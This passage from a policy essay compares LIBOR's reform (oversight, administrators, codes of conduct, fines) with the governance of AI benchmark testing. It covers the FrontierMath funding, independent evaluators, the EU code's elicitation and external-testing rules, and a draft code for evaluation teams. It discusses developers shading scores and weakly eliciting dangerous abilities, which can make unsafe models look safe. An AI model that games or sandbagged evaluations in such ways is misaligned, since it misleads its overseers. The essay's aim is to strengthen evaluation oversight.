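- Principle 17: an independent auditor should check that the administrator follows its own rules.

IOSCO's principles were recommendations, and most of its members did not regulate administrators at the time. IOSCO asked administrators to publish every year how far they complied and to explain any departures. A small administrator could meet many of the principles in simpler ways, but IOSCO allowed no such flexibility on the need for an active market.

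Principle 9 is the easiest to apply to AI. The fully specified score for the invented Model A, with its list of settings and other versions tested, is the kind of explanation it requires. Principle 5 would be a bigger change, because a developer would have to let customers and rivals question how it produced a score.

### What the new administrator could check

IOSCO (2014) reviewed ICE Benchmark Administration about two months after the handover and found significant progress. Panel banks held only four seats on the company's new oversight committee, while associations of LIBOR users held five. The other seats went to market infrastructure companies, the administrator, its parent and the firm that calculated the rate. IOSCO gives the total as 17, though the seats it lists add up to 18. Three central banks sent observers. The committee's duties included reviewing LIBOR's definition at least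 once a year and reporting suspicious submissions to the FCA, according to ICE Benchmark Administration's *LIBOR Oversight Committee Terms of Reference*.

The regulator had no seat. Wheatley had argued that it should judge the administrator from outside, which would be harder if its own staff had helped make the decisions.

The administrator also hired analysts to watch the submissions. Suppose a bank usually submits within two basis points of the panel's median, but one morning it submits a figure eight basis points higher, on a day when related markets have hardly moved. Software raises an alert, and an analyst looks at the deals and other evidence the bank must send every day. If these don't explain the figure, the analyst questions the bank and refers any unsatisfactory answer to the oversight committee.

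Such a system is good at catching large anomalies, but Deutsche Bank's change of half a basis point in 2005 would probably not have raised an alert. The administrator also had no legal power to audit the banks, so it depended on them for its evidence, though it had begun visiting them to review their procedures.

ICE Benchmark Administration's *Summary of ICE LIBOR Evolution* went further than earlier rules by requiring a bank with too few deals to follow a procedure it had agreed with the administrator, and to send its reasons and evidence for each submission. The bank could not use any factor that might give it a conflict of interest. The administrator therefore saw much more than the BBA had. But banks worried that publishing their submissions, even after three months, would reveal sensitive information and lead people to draw false conclusions about their health, so the administrator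 began publishing the figures without the banks' names. Outsiders could no longer compare a particular bank's submissions with other evidence of its health.

### An owner with an interest in volatility

IOSCO rated the new administrator only "Partly Implemented" on conflicts of interest. The administrator's parent, an exchange group, ran derivatives markets, and people trade more derivatives when interest rates are volatile. The group might therefore have profited from a more volatile LIBOR, though unlike a bank with a large swap position, it had no obvious reason to want the rate high or low.

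The reviewers did not accuse anyone of exploiting this, but they criticized the administrator for relying on its parent's code of conduct, which defined a conflict of interest as a conflict with the parent's best interests. Under that definition, an employee who helped the parent in a way that harmed LIBOR had no conflict. Staff pay also depended partly on the group's performance, and the administrator had disclosed its potential conflicts to the FCA but not to LIBOR's users.

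The transfer was still a great improvement on the BBA, whose members gained or lost millions with each basis-point move in the rate. The new owner had a smaller conflict of interest, in that it might want more trading, but it took an outside review to identify it.

IOSCO did not rate the administrators of LIBOR, EURIBOR or the equivalent Tokyo rate on Principle 7, because none of them had provided enough data to show that its rate was based on an active market. None had defined what it meant by an active market either. In 2017, Bailey doubted that even a well-governed LIBOR could last. By then the FCA had asked 49 banks for data on their borrowing, many more than the 20 that submitted to LIBOR, and Bailey said the evidence so far suggested that few large banks anywhere took many loans of three months or longer. Neither a different panel of banks nor a more independent administrator would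 therefore have solved the problem.

### Central banks that collect the data themselves

A central bank can both administer a benchmark and collect its data. Firms active in the sterling money markets have to send the Bank of England a daily record of individual deals, as its *Sterling Money Markets* explains. The Bank calculates SONIA from those records, under rules set out in its *SONIA key features and policies*. A firm that dislikes the result can't withdraw its data in protest, whereas LIBOR panel banks could threaten to leave, and Bailey and his colleagues spent a lot of time persuading them to stay.

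SONIA also once belonged to a trade association, the Wholesale Market Brokers' Association, which according to JD Supra ran it before the Bank of England took overall responsibility. The British authorities thus gave SONIA the public ownership that Wheatley had rejected for LIBOR. In the United States, the central bank administers SOFR and assesses itself against the same international standards, most recently in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Statement of Compliance with the IOSCO Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2026).

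Central banks also have a stake in the rates they publish. They try to steer overnight interest rates, so a published rate that strays from the target makes their policy look ineffective. But the borrower and lender on every loan know its true rate, so a central bank that altered the figures would risk one of them noticing a discrepancy.

A website that collects developers' own scores, checks them for oddities and publishes them in a table is doing the job that ICE Benchmark Administration did for LIBOR. To do the Bank of England's job, an organisation would have to run the tests itself, on models it had a right to examine.

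### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI runs its own tests, and no AI developer owns it. But it depended on OpenAI to fund its mathematics test, FrontierMath, and for a time could not disclose that funding. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms.

OpenAI commissioned 300 advanced problems from Epoch and owned them. It also contributed technical expertise. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore study problems that its rivals could not see. Even if it never trained a model on them, it could learn which kinds of reasoning and which tools were likely to raise a model's score.

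The contract also required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before naming it publicly as the sponsor. Epoch asked before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before it announced its o3 model in December. Epoch then acknowledged the partnership without explaining that OpenAI owned the problems and had seen the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know the details. Epoch was at fault for part of this secrecy, because the contract would have allowed it to tell them that an AI company was paying.

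The online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to the arrangement, and one commenter then urged Epoch to replace OpenAI's verbal promise not to train on the problems with a written one. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on a separate set of problems.

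That separate set was to contain 50 of the problems, and OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. This would make it harder to train on the answers, though OpenAI could afford to hire mathematicians to work them out. A set of 50 problems would also reveal only a large discrepancy. If a model's true score is 25%, its result on 50 problems has a standard error of about six points. If the two sets are equally hard, the gap between its scores on the 50 withheld problems and the other 250 would have to exceed about 13 points to be convincing.

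Epoch AI admitted it should have been more open. For future work, it promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly from the start. By then, OpenAI had commissioned even harder problems.

OpenAI's funding evidently did not stop Epoch from publishing an awkwardly low result for o3. The contract protected Epoch's freedom to publish results but not to name its funder, and readers needed to know both the results and the funder to judge the test.

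### How independent are AI's evaluators?

Several other organisations measure AI models without building them. Artificial Analysis is a private company that sells data and testing services to businesses. Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, began as a university research project and is now an investor-backed company that sells evaluations to AI developers. METR is a nonprofit that depends on donations. It has said that it does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models.

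Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested unreleased models under agreements with developers. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. AVERI promotes independent audits of AI developers and works out how auditors should conduct them. At launch, it did not plan to conduct audits itself.

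| Organisation | Owner | Main funding | Control of the method | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBA (LIBOR until 2014) | Banks' trade association | Member banks | BBA | Banks' opinions | Published every submission |
| ICE Benchmark Administration | Exchange group | Fees from users | Itself, with an oversight committee | Submissions and supporting evidence from banks | Daily rates; submissions later, without names |
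| Central banks (SONIA, SOFR) | Public institutions | Their own income | Central bank | Records of deals across the market | Daily rates, but not individual firms' deals |
| Epoch AI | Nonprofit | Donations and commissions, including from OpenAI | Epoch | Mostly released models | Results, but not OpenAI's FrontierMath problems |
| Artificial Analysis | Private company | Business customers | Itself | Mostly released models | Its own results |
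| Arena | Private company | Investors and customers, including developers | Arena, with visitors' votes | Released models, and others that developers enter | Ratings, but not those of many private versions |
| METR | Nonprofit | Donations | METR, within the access it gets | Unreleased models and private data, by agreement | Conclusions, but developers can redact evidence |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | Taxpayers | Itself | Unreleased models, by agreement | Its own reports, without sensitive details |
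| CAISI | US government | Taxpayers | Itself | Unreleased models, by agreement | Its own reports, without sensitive details |
| AVERI | Nonprofit | Donations | Proposes methods for auditors | None needed for its own research | Its own research |

No AI developer owns any of these evaluators. Their common weakness is that they have depended on developers' consent to examine models before release. Once a model is on sale, anyone can test it, but by then customers are already using it. The evaluators with the most access, such as METR, also have to accept the most restrictions on what they publish.

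Evaluators have much less trouble getting access to a model they can download. In September 2025 CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without needing DeepSeek's cooperation. But CAISI belongs to a government that wants American developers to stay ahead, so it had an interest in the result. Its findings could still be correct, but that interest is a reason to publish enough detail for evaluators in other countries to repeat the tests.

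Arena has a potential conflict of interest because it sells services to companies whose models it ranks, much as credit-rating agencies take fees from the companies whose bonds they rate. Visitors cast the votes, which limits how much Arena's staff could favour a customer, but Arena still decides how many model versions a developer may enter and which ratings to publish.

### The argument for outside administration

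Developers change their methods so often that even honest scores are hard to compare. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, it used 489 of the 500 tasks and gave the model a planning tool. For Claude 4, it used all 500 tasks, removed the tool and turned off the model's extended reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning back on. OpenAI used 477 tasks. A model that solves 400 of those 477 scores 83.9%, but on the full set it could score anywhere from 80.0% to 84.6%, a range often wider than the gap between leading models.

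An administrator that ran every model on the same tasks, with the same tools and number of attempts, would remove this source of confusion. It would also prevent developers from withholding poor scores or choosing the settings after seeing the results. If readers relied only on the administrator's figure, the weight of the developer's own report (w in the formula for the temptation to shade) would fall to zero. Developers could still train their models for the test, so the administrator would also need fresh questions.

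Car safety offers a precedent in Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash-test ratings since 1997. Carmakers take part voluntarily. At first they complained that the tests were so severe that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. If one AI developer began to advertise independently measured scores, its rivals might find it awkward to refuse the same tests. The precedent is less encouraging for unreleased models, because evaluators can't buy them the way car testers can buy cars.

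### Cost, leaks and weaker testing

Good tests are expensive, and the people who make them can't collect most of the benefit. Suppose a new test would cost $2 million and save its users $10 million by preventing bad purchases, but its maker could earn only a tenth of that saving. The maker would lose $1 million, so nobody would build it. Esposito and Zhang generalise this argument and conclude that private producers will invest too little in keeping AI benchmarks valid. They want sustained public or partly public funding.

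ICE Benchmark Administration could charge for LIBOR because contracts needed a new fixing every day. An AI score is harder to sell, since anyone who reads it can repeat it to everyone else. A levy on developers, proportional to their revenue, could fund evaluators instead. The money would still come from the companies being evaluated, but no company could withhold payment over a result it disliked.

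Outside testing also gives more people a chance to leak the questions. An administrator that held the answers to every major test would attract thieves, and developers would want to hire its staff. Enclaves and withheld questions reduce the risk, and dividing the tests among several organisations would limit the damage from any one leak. Leaving the tests with developers is hardly safer, because the company with the strongest reason to misuse the questions would already have them.

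A more serious objection is that outsiders may draw weaker performance from a model than its developer can, as may have happened when Epoch tested o3. This is unfair to the developer on a commercial test, and on a test of dangerous abilities it could make an unsafe model look safe.

Outside evaluators can run each test twice, once with a standard harness and once with the developer's own. If a model scores 62% with the standard harness and 71% with the developer's, customers learn that nine points depend on the harness. For dangerous abilities, the higher result should count, since a malicious user may also find a better harness. The developer would have an incentive to supply a weak harness for those tests, so the evaluator should ask for the one the developer uses in its commercial coding tests and have time to improve it.

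### Capture and the shortage of evaluators

An evaluator that hopes to test a developer's next model has a reason to be lenient about the current one, even if nobody makes a threat. If a developer can choose among three evaluators and invites back only the most lenient, the other two will understand that leniency was the reason. An evaluator that gets most of its funding from one company or donor faces the same pressure.

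It would help if a developer committed to several years of access before anyone knew the results, and agreed in advance which kinds of information it could redact and how quickly it had to respond to a draft. The evaluator could take money from several sources and give none of them a board seat. These are ordinary precautions, and the LIBOR review found some missing even at a company that regulators had helped to select. An outside body should therefore check whether the evaluator follows them.

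Finally, there may not be enough skilled people. As models improve, only the hardest questions distinguish between them, and few experts can write such questions. In Esposito and Zhang's model, the cost of a useful question rises at an increasing rate with the ability of the best models. They also use data on more than a thousand professionals from micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI work, to show that people with rare judgement can earn more. micro1 profits from demand for these experts, so it is not a neutral source. High pay also shows that experts are expensive, which is a smaller obstacle than if they were unavailable at any price.

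Developers already employ many of these experts and could contribute their private tests to a common pool. An outside body would run the tests on every company's models and publish the scores without revealing the questions. Each developer would be tempted to contribute tests on which its own models did well, so readers would need to know which developer contributed each test.

Evaluators could also save effort by checking a sample of results. Suppose a developer publishes 50 results, five of which it has exaggerated enough for a repeat test to expose. An evaluator that repeats five results at random has a 42% chance of catching at least one exaggeration. If it repeats ten, the chance rises to 69%. The developer must not know which results the evaluator will choose, and it must keep the model version and settings used for all 50 available until the evaluator has finished.

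## Codes of conduct for submitters

Even if outsiders repeat a sample of a developer's tests, the developer's own staff will still produce most of the published results. A code of conduct sets written rules for how these submitters prepare, approve, record and audit their submissions. Someone outside the team needs to check that they follow the rules.

A law can impose the same duties as a code of conduct, but a legislature writes it and courts enforce it. A technical standard sets out a procedure, such as how to count unfinished answers, but doesn't regulate who may pressure the person counting them. In a voluntary pledge, a company says what it intends to do, usually without appointing anyone to check.

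The LIBOR code combined private drafting with public enforcement. Wheatley wanted the new administrator to write the code with the banks, so that they could revise it as markets changed. According to HM Treasury, the regulator would then endorse the code as guidance on its more general rules. European law later made such codes compulsory. ICE Benchmark Administration's *LIBOR Code of Conduct* (2018) quotes the requirement that an administrator satisfy itself, at least once a year, that the banks are following its code.

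### The LIBOR code, rule by rule

ICE Benchmark Administration's *USD LIBOR Code of Conduct* (2022) is a late version of the code and covers 15 banks and five dollar tenors. Most of its rules correspond to something that went wrong during the years of manipulation.

The first rules limit what a submitter may use as evidence. Under the old system, a submitter could defend almost any figure near the market rate as an opinion. Wheatley's interim guidelines ranked the possible inputs, with the bank's own deals first, then other parties' deals, then quotes, and expert judgement only where there were no transaction data. The code also required a bank to decide in advance who could use discretion and in what circumstances, and to apply it consistently. The bank had to justify leaving out any relevant deal, so a submitter with three loans at 4.00%, 4.01% and 4.10% could no longer ignore the first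 two without explanation.

The code placed submitters in the department that managed the bank's own funding, or in a control function such as risk, and required them to sit out of earshot of the LIBOR derivatives traders. It barred traders from contacting submitters to influence a submission, or even to ask about one, and it barred banks from tying submitters' pay to any target that might tempt them to change a rate. A supervisor in New York emailed Deutsche Bank's request of November 2005 to London, so physical separation alone would not have stopped it. The ban on contact would have made the email a breach, whether or not the resulting rate was false.

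A second person had to review the data before each submission, and someone senior to the submitter had to sign it off "where appropriate". This makes it harder for one submitter to do a colleague a favour. It is much less effective against lowballing, because the pressure to lowball at Barclays in 2007 came from senior managers.

Traders as well as submitters had to complete training every year. Hayes and Palombo had argued that they were only asking submitters to choose among honest rates. A trader will find it hard to claim he didn't know any such request was improper if his bank has taught him so and recorded that he completed the course. But training does little to stop people who already know these requests are improper, as three former Deutsche Bank employees testified they had.

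In 2012, banks did not have to record the trades behind their submissions. The code required them to keep the submissions, the names of those who made and reviewed them, and the reasons for any use of discretion. They also had to keep reports of how much their derivatives positions would gain or lose if LIBOR moved. An investigator could then compare a submission with the bank's financial interest in it. Academic researchers had been able to estimate that interest only from share prices. Submitters had to use recorded phones and messaging systems to discuss submissions, but face-to-face conversations were exempt and left no record.

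A Barclays manager's call to the BBA in 2007 had not stopped the lowballing. The code also required staff to report suspicious behaviour to their bank's compliance department. The bank had to exclude any deal it reasonably suspected of being manipulative and tell the administrator. If it suspected anyone of manipulating LIBOR, including a rival, it had to notify the FCA without delay.

The BBA had also lacked effective inspection. The code required three layers of control inside each bank: checks by the submitting team, reviews by the compliance department, and internal audits of both. Compliance staff had to visit the submitters' and traders' floors at least once a month. An external auditor examined the data and the bank's compliance every two years. The auditor could find missing records or an unexplained change in method, but could not determine what an honest submitter should have believed.

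Finally, the code required each bank to name everyone involved and to put a group of senior people in charge of oversight. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Financial Benchmarks* (2015) explains that Wheatley had recommended a regulated role (CF40) for the person who managed the submitting team. Previously, it could be unclear who was responsible when a trader made a request, a submitter went along with it and a manager never heard about it.

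### What the regulator found in 2015

Between August 2014 and June 2015, the FCA visited twelve banks and brokers and questioned their managers, compliance staff and traders. It excluded LIBOR because it had recently done considerable work assessing the panel banks' controls. The review is therefore evidence of whether firms applied the lessons of LIBOR elsewhere, but only indirect evidence of how well they followed LIBOR's own code.

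Every firm had made changes, but none had finished. Some could not list all the financial benchmarks that they administered, published or contributed to. Six had not realised that prices they published might count as financial benchmarks. On one desk, nobody oversaw the changes a trader made to submissions. Only some firms had proper oversight systems, and the managers' new message about conduct had not always reached the trading desks. One firm conveyed it directly by telling traders exactly why some of their former colleagues no longer worked there.

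Most firms' training covered no financial benchmark except LIBOR, and several firms also concentrated their monitoring on it. They had evidently acted where regulators had punished people and done much less elsewhere. If a code for AI covered only tests of biological risk, developers might likewise keep careful records for those tests but handle coding scores as they did before.

The Financial Conduct Authority credited fines with prompting firms to change. That is plausible, though the regulator had imposed many of the fines itself. The effect of the code is much harder to isolate, because the findings against Barclays, statutory regulation, the new administrator and the code all came within a few years of one another. The statistical link between banks' submissions and their interests had also already faded by 2011. Enforcement partly shaped even the wording of the reforms, since HM Treasury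 modelled Wheatley's interim guidelines closely on undertakings in Barclays' settlement with the American derivatives regulator.

LIBOR cannot show whether the code changed banks' behaviour or only recorded the caution that fear of fines had already produced, because the rules applied to the whole panel. Separating the two would require a comparison such as ten banks facing the same threat of fines, five of which adopted the code a year before the rest. The code might also have kept banks cautious after the fear wore off, which would be a good reason to have one, but LIBOR closed before anyone could find out.

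### The European code for AI

AI's closest equivalent to the LIBOR code is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which covers models that people can use for many kinds of task. Its Safety and Security chapter is about "systemic risk", the European Union's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as help with making weapons. Scores for coding or office work in a launch post therefore fall largely outside that chapter.

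Independent experts chosen by the Commission led the drafting, which took nine months. They call the code a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, in a statement reproduced on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. The Act is binding, but the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can either sign the code or show another way that they meet their obligations. This is close to Wheatley's original design, in which detailed guidance sat beneath binding rules.

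Three parts of the code resemble rules in the LIBOR code. The first, on elicitation, is aimed at developers that find little danger because they barely tested for it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use methods at least as good as the state of the art and match the abilities of people who might misuse the model. That could mean giving the model more computing time or better tools, or training it further.

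The code goes further than LIBOR's audit in one respect, by requiring outside evaluators to test the model itself. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified, independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, and must give them adequate access. That access can include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

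A developer does not need external evaluators if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it cannot secure any after reasonable efforts. LIBOR banks had no similar exemption from their audits if they failed to find an accountant. The second exemption is understandable because skilled AI evaluators are much scarcer than accountants, but a developer could make it more likely to apply by offering evaluators only two weeks' notice and strictly limiting what they can publish. Whether this would work depends largely on what counts as reasonable efforts. Even if external evaluators do test the model, they may never see the developer's records, so the developer could pass their test while concealing nine earlier runs of its own.

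The third part, Commitment 8, requires developers to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. This division of responsibilities resembles the layers of control in a LIBOR bank. Developers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses how developers should interpret the commitment. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might turn such commitments into an internal document.

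The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers of such models, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent developers its first formal requests three weeks later. Developers whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions. The Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which may be valuable because much of the best evidence in the LIBOR case came from inside the banks. But the Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

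Access to documents may not be enough either. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that developers decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels them to disclose that they made these choices. Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating what developers choose. The LIBOR code dealt with the same problem by requiring banks to record their reasons whenever they used judgement.

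### Standards for reporting a test

Other documents for AI are closer to technical standards. In early 2026 the American standards agency NIST circulated AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March and described adoption as voluntary. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents its researchers' findings on the reliability of AI agents, which are relevant to the difference between answering correctly once and answering correctly every time.

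The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) also covers automated tests, but not how to interpret the results. An evaluator could fully follow good testing practice and still have a bonus that depends on the score.

STREAM, a reporting standard from 2025, lists what a developer should disclose about its tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria include the number of questions, the exact model version, the elicitation method, how human experts performed, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared STREAM with that spring's reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

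For most of the tests, two of the researchers independently judged whether the developer had satisfied each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then discussed their disagreements, voting on the few they could not settle, and invited the companies to object. These were the results for each developer's best-documented test:

| Model | Criteria at least partly satisfied | Criteria that applied | Share |
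|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 | 20 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 19 | 26% |

Of the 23 criteria in the main tally, 16 had been partly or fully met by at least one developer, so it would help if developers copied one another's best practices. No developer had met any of the other seven, even partly. No report gave an example question from any test, a full account of elicitation, or the conditions under which the developer would have reached a different verdict.

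Such omissions can change what a reader concludes. On a test of virology troubleshooting, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer. When the test's maker, SecureBio, required them to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Google compared Gemini with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, and Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the others. (On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version.)

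The study is too small to rank companies, because it covers one report from each and only the chemical and biological benchmarks. The researchers also helped create STREAM. The developers wrote their reports before STREAM existed, so low scores do not mean anyone broke a promise. The researchers had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

Evaluation Cards, a system built by Reuel and colleagues, gathers published results automatically and marks what is missing, so developers don't have to fill in another form. For the typical AI benchmark, it found only 10.7% of the desired documentation. In 94 of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold, though some differences may be due to chance. The system gives no grades and sets no pass mark. Reuel and colleagues argue that manual checklists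 have rarely caught on, which is a fair warning to supporters of STREAM. But gaps in a public database will embarrass developers only if customers look at it.

### A draft code for an AI developer

None of these documents tells a developer what to do when a product manager leans on an evaluator over an ordinary commercial score. A short code based on LIBOR's might read as follows:

1. Inputs: before testing starts, the evaluation team writes a plan that fixes the model version, questions, harness, number of attempts, computing budget and stopping point. It publishes the result of that plan. If it departs from the plan, it publishes both results and the reason. It works at least as hard to elicit dangerous abilities as commercial ones.
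2. Separation: evaluators do not report to the teams that build or sell the model, and their bonuses do not depend on scores or launch dates. Other staff may ask for a new run only through a logged request.
3. Sign-off: a second evaluator checks the raw results, and a senior person outside the product team approves them. After the launch, someone compares the published claims with the record.
4. Training: evaluators, product staff and executives learn every year which requests are improper, using real examples.
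5. Records: the company keeps every run for five years, including abandoned runs and those of unreleased versions, with the settings, requests and reasons.
6. Suspicious results: staff report leaked questions, deliberately weak elicitation and improper pressure. The company withdraws any affected score and tells the external auditor.
7. External audit: at each major launch, an auditor chooses a sample of published results, traces them back to the records and reruns some of them.
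8. Named executive: one executive signs a public statement that the results follow this code, with a list of every exception.

The main departure from LIBOR's code is the timing of the audit. At Anthropic's recent pace of about one model every ten weeks, a developer audited every two years would release about ten models between audits. The sixth rule also needs a new recipient for reports, since AI has no counterpart to LIBOR's administrator. An auditor could receive reports about commercial scores, and a regulator could receive those about dangerous abilities.

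### The night before launch

Suppose an evaluation team has planned a coding test of 500 tasks, with one attempt at each. The model solves 357, or 71.4%. A rival advertises 73%. The evening before the launch, the product team writes that a server fault disrupted the test and asks the team to rerun 18 of the tasks the model failed.

The request may be reasonable. Under the code, it goes into the log, and an evaluator checks the server's records and finds that the fault affected 40 tasks, of which the model solved 22 and failed 18. The model solved 335 of the 460 unaffected tasks, or 72.8%. For simplicity, suppose it has the same chance of solving each of the 40 on a fresh attempt.

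If the team reruns only the 18 failures, the model should solve about 13 of them, and its score will rise to about 74.0%, ahead of the rival's. If the team reruns all 40, the model should solve about 29, and the score will be about 72.8%, just behind the rival's. Both methods correct for a real fault, but the first gives the model a second chance at its failures while keeping all its successes.

The evaluators should therefore rerun all 40 tasks, and a colleague should confirm the list from the server's records before anyone sees the new answers. The company then publishes the new score alongside the original 71.4%, and the executive lists the rerun as an exception. If there is no time to do this before the launch, the company can publish the original score or leave the test out of the launch post until the rerun is ready. If the server's records show no fault, the evaluators refuse the request.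 If the product manager has written "we need 73", they report the message too, because asking for a particular number is improper even when the fault is real.

### When the whole company wants a high score

Moving evaluators to another department protects them from the product manager, but it helps less if the pressure comes from the chief executive. A LIBOR trader wanted a high rate on some days and a low one on others, and colleagues in the funding department had little reason to care which. Almost everyone at an AI developer benefits if its model looks good, including the evaluators, who still work for the company and may own its shares.

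The size of the stake matters, though. If a better score would add 0.1% to the company's value, an evaluator with $2 million in shares would gain $2,000, while a founder with $5 billion would gain $5 million. Separation therefore still helps somewhat, because the evaluators have less to gain than the people above them. Senior sign-off helps much less, as it did against lowballing, because it gives the decision to someone with a larger stake. A director who owns no shares would be a better choice to sign off. Internal reports of suspicious results also help less if they end up with the people who wanted the score, and the named executive's signature does little good unless somebody outside the company can penalize a false one.

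Interests within a company are more divided over tests for dangerous abilities. The company may want a low result, but some of its safety staff will have joined because they worry about such dangers. Separation and whistleblower protection should therefore work better for these tests.

Test plans, records and external audits depend least on anyone's motives, if outsiders can see them. A developer could file each plan with its auditor before testing, or publish a hash of it, so that nobody could rewrite it after seeing the score. Advance registration is rare. Reuel and colleagues included a field for it in their database, and found that field was empty for every AI benchmark.

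Automation would also help. The LIBOR code let banks skip the second person's check if a computer system submitted the data, nobody could alter them, and the bank monitored the system. An AI developer's software could likewise run the agreed test and send the score to the auditor and the product team at the same time. The product team could still press for a favourable plan, but only before anyone knew the result.

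## Penalties, and submitters who stop reporting

An executive has more reason to check a statement before signing it if a regulator can fine the company for a false one. But where reporting is voluntary, the company can also avoid the fine by reporting nothing.

If shading would bring a submitter $1 million a year and raise its yearly chance of a fine by ten percentage points, a fine of more than $10 million would deter it. An honest submitter also risks a fine, because it may make a mistake or fail to convince an investigator that it believed its own estimate. If that risk is 1% a year, and reporting is worth $200,000 a year to the submitter, it will stop reporting once the fine exceeds $20 million. A fine between $10 million and $20 million therefore deters shading without driving honest submitters away. But if their risk is 4%, they will stop reporting once the fine exceeds $5 million,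 so any fine large enough to deter shading will also drive them away.

More generally, let G be the gain from shading, p the extra chance of a fine that shading brings, V the value of reporting honestly, and q an honest submitter's chance of a fine. A fine can deter shading without driving honest submitters away only if G/p is smaller than V/q. Raising the fine changes neither ratio. Better records can raise p, and protection for honest mistakes can lower q. Making reporting compulsory instead removes the option to stop.

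A LIBOR bank gained little except prestige from a seat on the panel, so V was small. Coding scores are some of a developer's best advertising, so it will accept a fair amount of legal risk to keep publishing them. It would lose much less by withholding the results of a test of whether its model can help make weapons. Fines are therefore most likely to stop developers from reporting on dangerous abilities.

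### Nine billion dollars in fines

By August 2017, authorities in several countries had fined nine banks about $9 billion over LIBOR and similar rates. The average fine of $1 billion equals the profit from about 128,000 favours like the one that earned Deutsche Bank $7,800 in 2005.

The British Parliament also created a new criminal offence. Prosecutors had relied on the much older offence of conspiracy to defraud, and the courts have since overturned eight of the nine convictions. Section 91 of the Financial Services Act 2012, in force since April 2013, makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly make a false or misleading statement for use in setting a financial benchmark. Recklessness covers a submitter who suspects that a figure is wrong and sends it in anyway. A second offence in the same section covers sham trades and other conduct intended to create a false impression of a price or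 interest rate. Parliament later raised the maximum sentence from seven years in prison to ten. Prosecutors still have to prove what was in the submitter's mind, so the new wording only partly solves the problem of vague questions.

Suspicious submissions faded after 2010, and Gandhi and colleagues conclude from this that large penalties and the loss of reputation can deter misconduct. Private lawsuits looked less promising. Strimling (2014), in *Who put the "lie" in LIBOR (and who should take it out)?*, surveyed the main American claims, from antitrust to breach of contract. Many were plausible, but plaintiffs would struggle to prove that the banks were liable, that their own losses were significant, or both. Strimling concluded that lawsuits would not deter banks enough and that preventing misconduct would depend mainly on rules set in advance.

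### Banks that wanted to leave

The banks that stayed on the LIBOR panel after the fines had to keep giving opinions about a market with very few deals. A bank had little evidence to defend an honest figure, so q in the formula was high. Bailey called the banks' discomfort "understandable" and said that many wanted to stop as soon as they could.

The Financial Conduct Authority feared that if one bank left, others would follow. Departures also make the remaining banks' position harder, because each has more influence over the rate and more to explain if somebody questions it. If eight of sixteen banks leave, and the administrator still drops the top and bottom quarters, each submission that counts makes up a quarter of the fixing instead of an eighth.

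European rules then let the regulator compel banks to submit for only two years (legislators extended this to five in 2019), and most banks thought that moving contracts off LIBOR would take four or five. Bailey also thought it wrong to make banks provide expert judgement indefinitely, so he asked the whole panel to stay voluntarily until the end of 2021 but kept the option of compelling them. That threat probably made his request more persuasive, since a bank that refused might have had to submit anyway.

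Evans and Abrantes-Metz had predicted that after the scandal few banks would want to volunteer for any survey based on quotes. They suggested requiring any bank that wanted to trade in the market to report as well.

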